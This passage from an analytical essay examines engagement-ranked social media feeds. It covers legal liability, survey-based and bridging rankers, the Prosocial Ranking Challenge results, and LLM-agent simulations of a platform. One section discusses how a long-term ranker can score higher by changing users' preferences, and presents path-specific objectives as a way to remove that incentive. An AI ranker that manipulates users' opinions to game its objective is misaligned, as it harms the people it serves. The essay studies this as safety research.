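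How often users have harmful experiences doesn't show whether ranking causes them. A company would have much better evidence if it tested its feed with viewing time as a ranking signal for some users and without it for others, then asked both groups how they were doing. Outsiders usually can't run that test, which is one argument for expecting the company to do so.

If courts punish companies for what they know, however, managers may avoid commissioning internal studies that could be used against the company in court. A duty to assess risks reduces this problem, because failing to assess them is itself a breach. In negligence cases, a court can also consider what a reasonably careful company would have found out.

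### The case against liability

Meta's point about other platforms is serious. Suppose 10 in every 100 teenagers would develop an anxiety disorder anyway, and a feed raises the figure to 12. Among a million teenagers, the feed has caused 20,000 disorders. But for each of the 120,000 who have a disorder, the chance that the feed caused it is only 2 in 12, or about 17 per cent. Civil courts normally require a cause to be more likely than not, so on this evidence alone the company could win every individual case.

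Regulators and public nuisance claims can deal with the total instead, but someone still has to show that the feed caused the rise from 10 to 12. Much of the evidence on dependence can't show this, since unhappy people may use these systems more. The settlement doesn't show it either. The states argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026), and a company facing that risk might settle even a case it expected to win.

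Free speech is a further obstacle in the United States. A newspaper editor can put a burglary on the front page because it will sell papers, and readers who lose sleep over it can't sue her. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that platforms also engage in protected expression when they choose posts according to their own content standards. It left open whether this applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. A company that argues that nobody meant anything by its ranking may therefore weaken its claim that the ranking is speech.

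Remedies can also restrict users' rights. To limit teenagers' use, Meta has to work out who is a teenager, which means collecting information about everyone. Lawfare argues that this threatens people's ability to use the internet anonymously. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) quotes a similar concern about data collection and a worry that governments could infringe children's rights to speak and find information.

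Heavy use alone does not prove that a product is defective. Good novels keep people up at night, and some of the retention gains in A/B tests probably came from better recommendations. The Commission's February finding is more open to this objection, because infinite scroll also serves people who are happy to keep scrolling. Its November finding rests on the narrower complaint that the feed can keep showing people videos they have explicitly asked to see less of. A company would find it hard to defend that as giving users what they want.

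## Can a different objective prevent the effect?

The European Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time to recommend videos. TikTok could instead use a different signal, such as survey answers, or favour a different kind of content. It could also keep viewing time but stop rewarding the system for changing users, or let users choose the ranker themselves. Each remedy creates a new proxy, which someone may learn to game.

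### Asking people what they want

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a day-long workshop on alternatives to engagement. The 18 participants came from seven large platforms and several research institutions. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?"

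A platform can survey people about only a tiny fraction of the posts they see, so it trains a model to predict the other answers. One platform said its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's real answers. At that level, a post whose predicted answer is one standard deviation above average will get a real answer only a fifth of a standard deviation above average. Even rough predictions can be useful, though. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

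The new proxy is the predicted survey answer. A publisher could game it with posts that feel worthwhile, such as an uplifting story with invented details. The company could game it too. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it can experiment with wording until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

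### Less engagement now, more later

A company is more likely to adopt a new signal that also brings people back. Chronological feeds do this poorly. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day than other users.

Ranking by signals of quality has done better. YouTube began to demote videos it considered trashy or tabloid-like. Three weeks later, people were watching 0.5 per cent less, but by three months viewing had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the ranking terms that demoted clickbait and other low-quality posts. These users were more active than everyone else after a month, but less active after two years.

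According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. After a test that short, YouTube would probably have rejected its change and Facebook would have approved its own. Companies may therefore keep some low-quality content that would be profitable to remove, because they measure the effects too early.

Longer tests would not solve everything, because a feed that slowly builds a habit people regret could also look better after two years than after two weeks. The evidence comes from the companies themselves, partly through leaked documents. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves long-term retention. The 2026 questionnaire system increased the time people spent in a video app, but its test lasted only seven days.

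### Ranking for approval across a divide

Bridging favours content that people on opposing sides both value. Suppose Democrats rate one post 5 out of 5 and Republicans rate it 2, while both groups rate another post 3. Ranking by the average puts the first post on top, with 3.5 against 3, but a bridging ranker that uses the lower of the two ratings puts the second on top, with 3 against 2.

Twitter used a related method for Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, in which users write corrections to posts. The company's researchers found that notes supported by a more diverse group of users were more helpful and better at correcting false information. An internal Facebook study from 2020 found that comments tended to be better when a politically mixed audience engaged with them.

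Here the new proxy is approval from both sides. A campaign could game it by telling its supporters to pose as opponents. A post could also do well by attacking a minority that both sides dislike.

### Five rankers on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested bridging and related ideas during the 2024 US presidential election. They held a competition for new rankers, chose three entries with the help of expert judges, and added two of their own. Their study included 9,386 people and ran from September 2024 to February 2025.

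A browser extension sent the first few dozen posts in each person's Facebook, X or Reddit feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the person saw them. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the five rankers or to a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking.

The table shows each ranker's effect compared with the control group. Effects on affective polarisation and on an index of people's experiences on the platforms are in standard deviations, and effects on active time are in minutes a day. A dagger marks effects statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

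| What the ranker did | Polarisation | Experiences | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Also moved hostile posts down | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Replaced political posts with ones that challenge party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Replaced political posts with ones that both parties would value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
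| Added news from reliable sources | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, pooled | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

The polarisation index combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they would be having friends from it. It fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. People rated their own party about 40 degrees warmer than the other on a 100-degree feeling thermometer, and the rankers narrowed this gap by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's average growth of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth. In the earlier experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which moved hostile posts down on X, the reduction was 2.1 degrees.

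The evidence for the 1.5-degree fall is weaker than the evidence for the change in the index. Taken alone, the thermometer result is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level and is compatible with anything from a fall of 3 degrees to no change. The index result is significant at that level, but would not be after the strictest correction for testing ten main outcomes.

About half of the fall in the index came from people liking their own party less. If a platform made this index its objective, a ranker could therefore score well by making people dislike both parties equally.

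People spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. A less polarising feed therefore need not reduce a platform's viewing time. However, the pooled time figures almost exactly match the combined figures for the first two rankers in the table, which suggests that the pooled figures reflect little of the other three rankers' effects. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a gain of only about 8 seconds on X.

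The ranker closest to bridging by approval, which showed posts that both parties would value, had the smallest effect on polarisation, though the differences between rankers in this effect could be due to chance. Its users spent about 30 seconds less a day on X.

People also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the rankers that added news or challenged stereotypes. Well-being, empathy, knowledge of the news and support for partisan violence did not change significantly. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

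The extension worked only in the Chrome browser on computers, so participants' phones still showed the ordinary feeds. This probably weakened the effects on opinions. Participants could also have moved some of the time missing from Facebook to their phones, where the researchers couldn't record it.

Many people also dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 people answered the final survey in January. Dropout was similar across the groups, so it probably didn't create the difference between them, but people willing to keep such an extension may not be typical. Three of the rankers did not start until October, so their users had seen the new feeds for only about three months by the final survey.

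Stray and colleagues decided in advance to pool the rankers, which made a small effect easier to detect. Pooling helps show whether alternatives of this kind can reduce polarisation on average, but a platform would have to choose one. The effect may also have depended on X, since it was about half as large and not statistically significant among people who had not used X before the changes began.

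The experiment could not test whether people would game the rankers, because nobody had a reason to tailor posts to rankers that served only a few thousand people. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a whole platform changes, since creators would respond by making more constructive content. But creators could also learn to imitate whatever the software recognises as constructive. The researchers dropped a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly detected long comments. If a platform had used it, people could have moved up the feed by padding their comments.

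### Simulations of a whole platform

In a simulation, researchers can change everyone's feed at once. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, used a language model to play 500 users, with profiles based on an American election survey. The users wrote posts, reposted and followed one another. Half of each user's feed came from accounts they followed, and half from popular posts by others.

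About 92 per cent of follows were between users in the same political group, and a tenth of the users had more than three-quarters of the followers. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six reforms, in more extreme forms than a real platform would plausibly adopt.

A chronological feed spread attention much more evenly, with the most popular user averaging 56 followers instead of 203, but it strengthened the link between strong partisanship and influence. Promoting posts that scored well for qualities such as empathy and reasoning weakened that link and raised the share of follows across political groups from about 8 to 13 per cent. However, it also concentrated attention on fewer posts. Demoting popular posts reduced inequality but had little other effect. Showing more posts from the other side, hiding follower and repost counts, and hiding biographies made little difference to these problems.

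Larooij and Törnberg suspect that reposting causes the problems, because emotional reposts determine who becomes visible and gains followers. They say the problems arose without a recommendation algorithm, but their basic version recommended popular posts. Users still clustered by party in the chronological version, which supports part of the claim. The link between partisanship and followers was weak to begin with (an average correlation of 0.11) and almost absent in one of the five runs.

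It is also uncertain whether a language model reacts to a feed as people do. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a larger simulation, with 13,835 users, in which moving verified news up the feed increased engagement with news more than adding news or celebrity endorsements did. The effect of adding news was similar to that found in an experiment on people. Larooij and Törnberg had no such check for their six reforms, and they call their findings a starting point. The title of another paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), is a reason to treat the findings as only a starting point for now.

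### Giving no credit for changing the user

None of these remedies removes the incentive to steer users. A ranker that learns from survey answers over a long period can still score higher by changing users so that they give more favourable answers.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove that incentive. The paper calls something "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be and deliberate influence can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs may be an example.

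Everitt and colleagues diagram a feed in which posts affect clicks both directly and through the reader's later opinions. An ordinary long-term objective counts both paths, but a path-specific objective counts only the direct one. To calculate it, the designer replaces the opinions that the posts would produce with those the reader would have had under some default, such as a random feed. A simpler version assumes that the reader's opinions stay as they are now.

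The invented reader acquires a taste for sensation after two sensational items, so an ordinary objective scores ten sensational items at 8 and ten news items at 6. If the calculation holds her chance of clicking on sensation at its original 0.4, ten sensational items score only 10 × 0.4 = 4, and the system shows her news. If she picks up the taste from a friend instead, the calculation starts from her new chance of 0.9, and the system shows her sensational items. The system can therefore respond to a change in her tastes, but causing one does not raise its score.

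A system trained this way may still change users' preferences by accident. The posts that interest a reader most may also be the ones that radicalise her, in which case the system would show them because she clicks on them now. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues, where users become more interested in whatever they see. Preferences still drifted, but less than before and with little loss of accuracy. They also drifted somewhat when the system chose articles at random. The method is therefore safe only where unintended influence does little harm, which is difficult to prove.

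The new proxy is the designer's estimate of what the reader's opinions would have been. Experiments alone can't establish the score beyond a single step, because it combines the effects of one feed with the opinions a different feed would have produced. A company could game the estimate by choosing a default feed that already encourages heavy use.

A company could also decide that a profitable path isn't delicate. In their simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but allowed the system to build loyalty, since good service earns loyalty. But compulsion can also bring users back, so Nadia's extra scrolling might have counted as loyalty. A/B tests could also undo the protection, because engineers who train rankers with a path-specific objective and then launch whichever has the best retention may again select rankers that change users.

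### Letting users choose

Users could instead decide what the ranker should favour. Most platforms at the workshop said that no more than a few per cent of their users use any ranking control other than following accounts. Default settings have far more effect. An internal Meta document from 2021 reports that only 0.72 per cent of people chose to hide like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35 per cent left the counts hidden when that was the default.

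Feedback controls can improve ranking even if they are rarely used. Facebook trained a model on negative feedback, such as clicks on the small X in the corner of a post. Using the model's predictions in ranking reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10 per cent. Once complaints serve as a proxy in ranking, people game them by reporting or blocking posts to hurt the other side. Some platforms therefore limit how much such signals count, or give less weight to users they don't trust.

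A chatbot could let people describe the feed they want in their own words. Workshop participants liked the idea but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences.

People could also hand the choice to a ranker run by another company. The browser extension used by Stray and colleagues shows that outsiders can rerank a feed, though it worked only on computers and added a delay of a second or two. An outside company would have its own proxy, such as the number of subscribers who stay, which it could raise by serving people well or by telling them that their side is always right.

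### Who decides what counts as prosocial?

Critics can reasonably object that a "prosocial" objective is itself political. One of the five rankers moved down posts that expressed moral outrage. That may improve a conversation, but it could also reduce the audience for people protesting against a real injustice. Another excluded strongly partisan and very pessimistic posts from the material it added. The ranker based on approval from both parties used a language model to judge what average Republicans and Democrats would value, and the researchers did not systematically validate the model's judgements.

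Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it or enforce consensus. They also acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence linking affective polarisation to political violence or support for undemocratic norms. People who agree on the facts could therefore disagree about whether a platform should try to reduce polarisation.

Path-specific objectives raise the same issue, because someone has to decide which of a user's attitudes are delicate. Most people would probably object to a feed designed to change their vote, but not to an app designed to make them enjoy running.

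Defenders of prosocial ranking can reply that no feed is neutral. Switching on X's algorithm moved some users' opinions to the right, and a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. Their reply is a good answer to the claim that leaving engagement ranking alone keeps politics out of the feed, but it doesn't give a company the right to choose which political effects its users should experience.

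Engagement ranking can change opinions without anyone intending it to, whereas a company that ranks posts to reduce partisan hostility is trying to change how people feel. If the company did this secretly, it would fit the definition of manipulation as intentional hidden influence better than engagement ranking does. It could publish the objective and let people turn the ranking off, though the figures on user controls suggest that few would.

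Governments could set the objective instead, but a government may prefer a calm public to a critical one. Some changes need less agreement about politics than others. If a platform shows people fewer of the posts they have asked not to see, it can justify the change by pointing to their requests. It has to defend a view of what citizens should feel about one another if it designs a feed to make people like their political opponents more.
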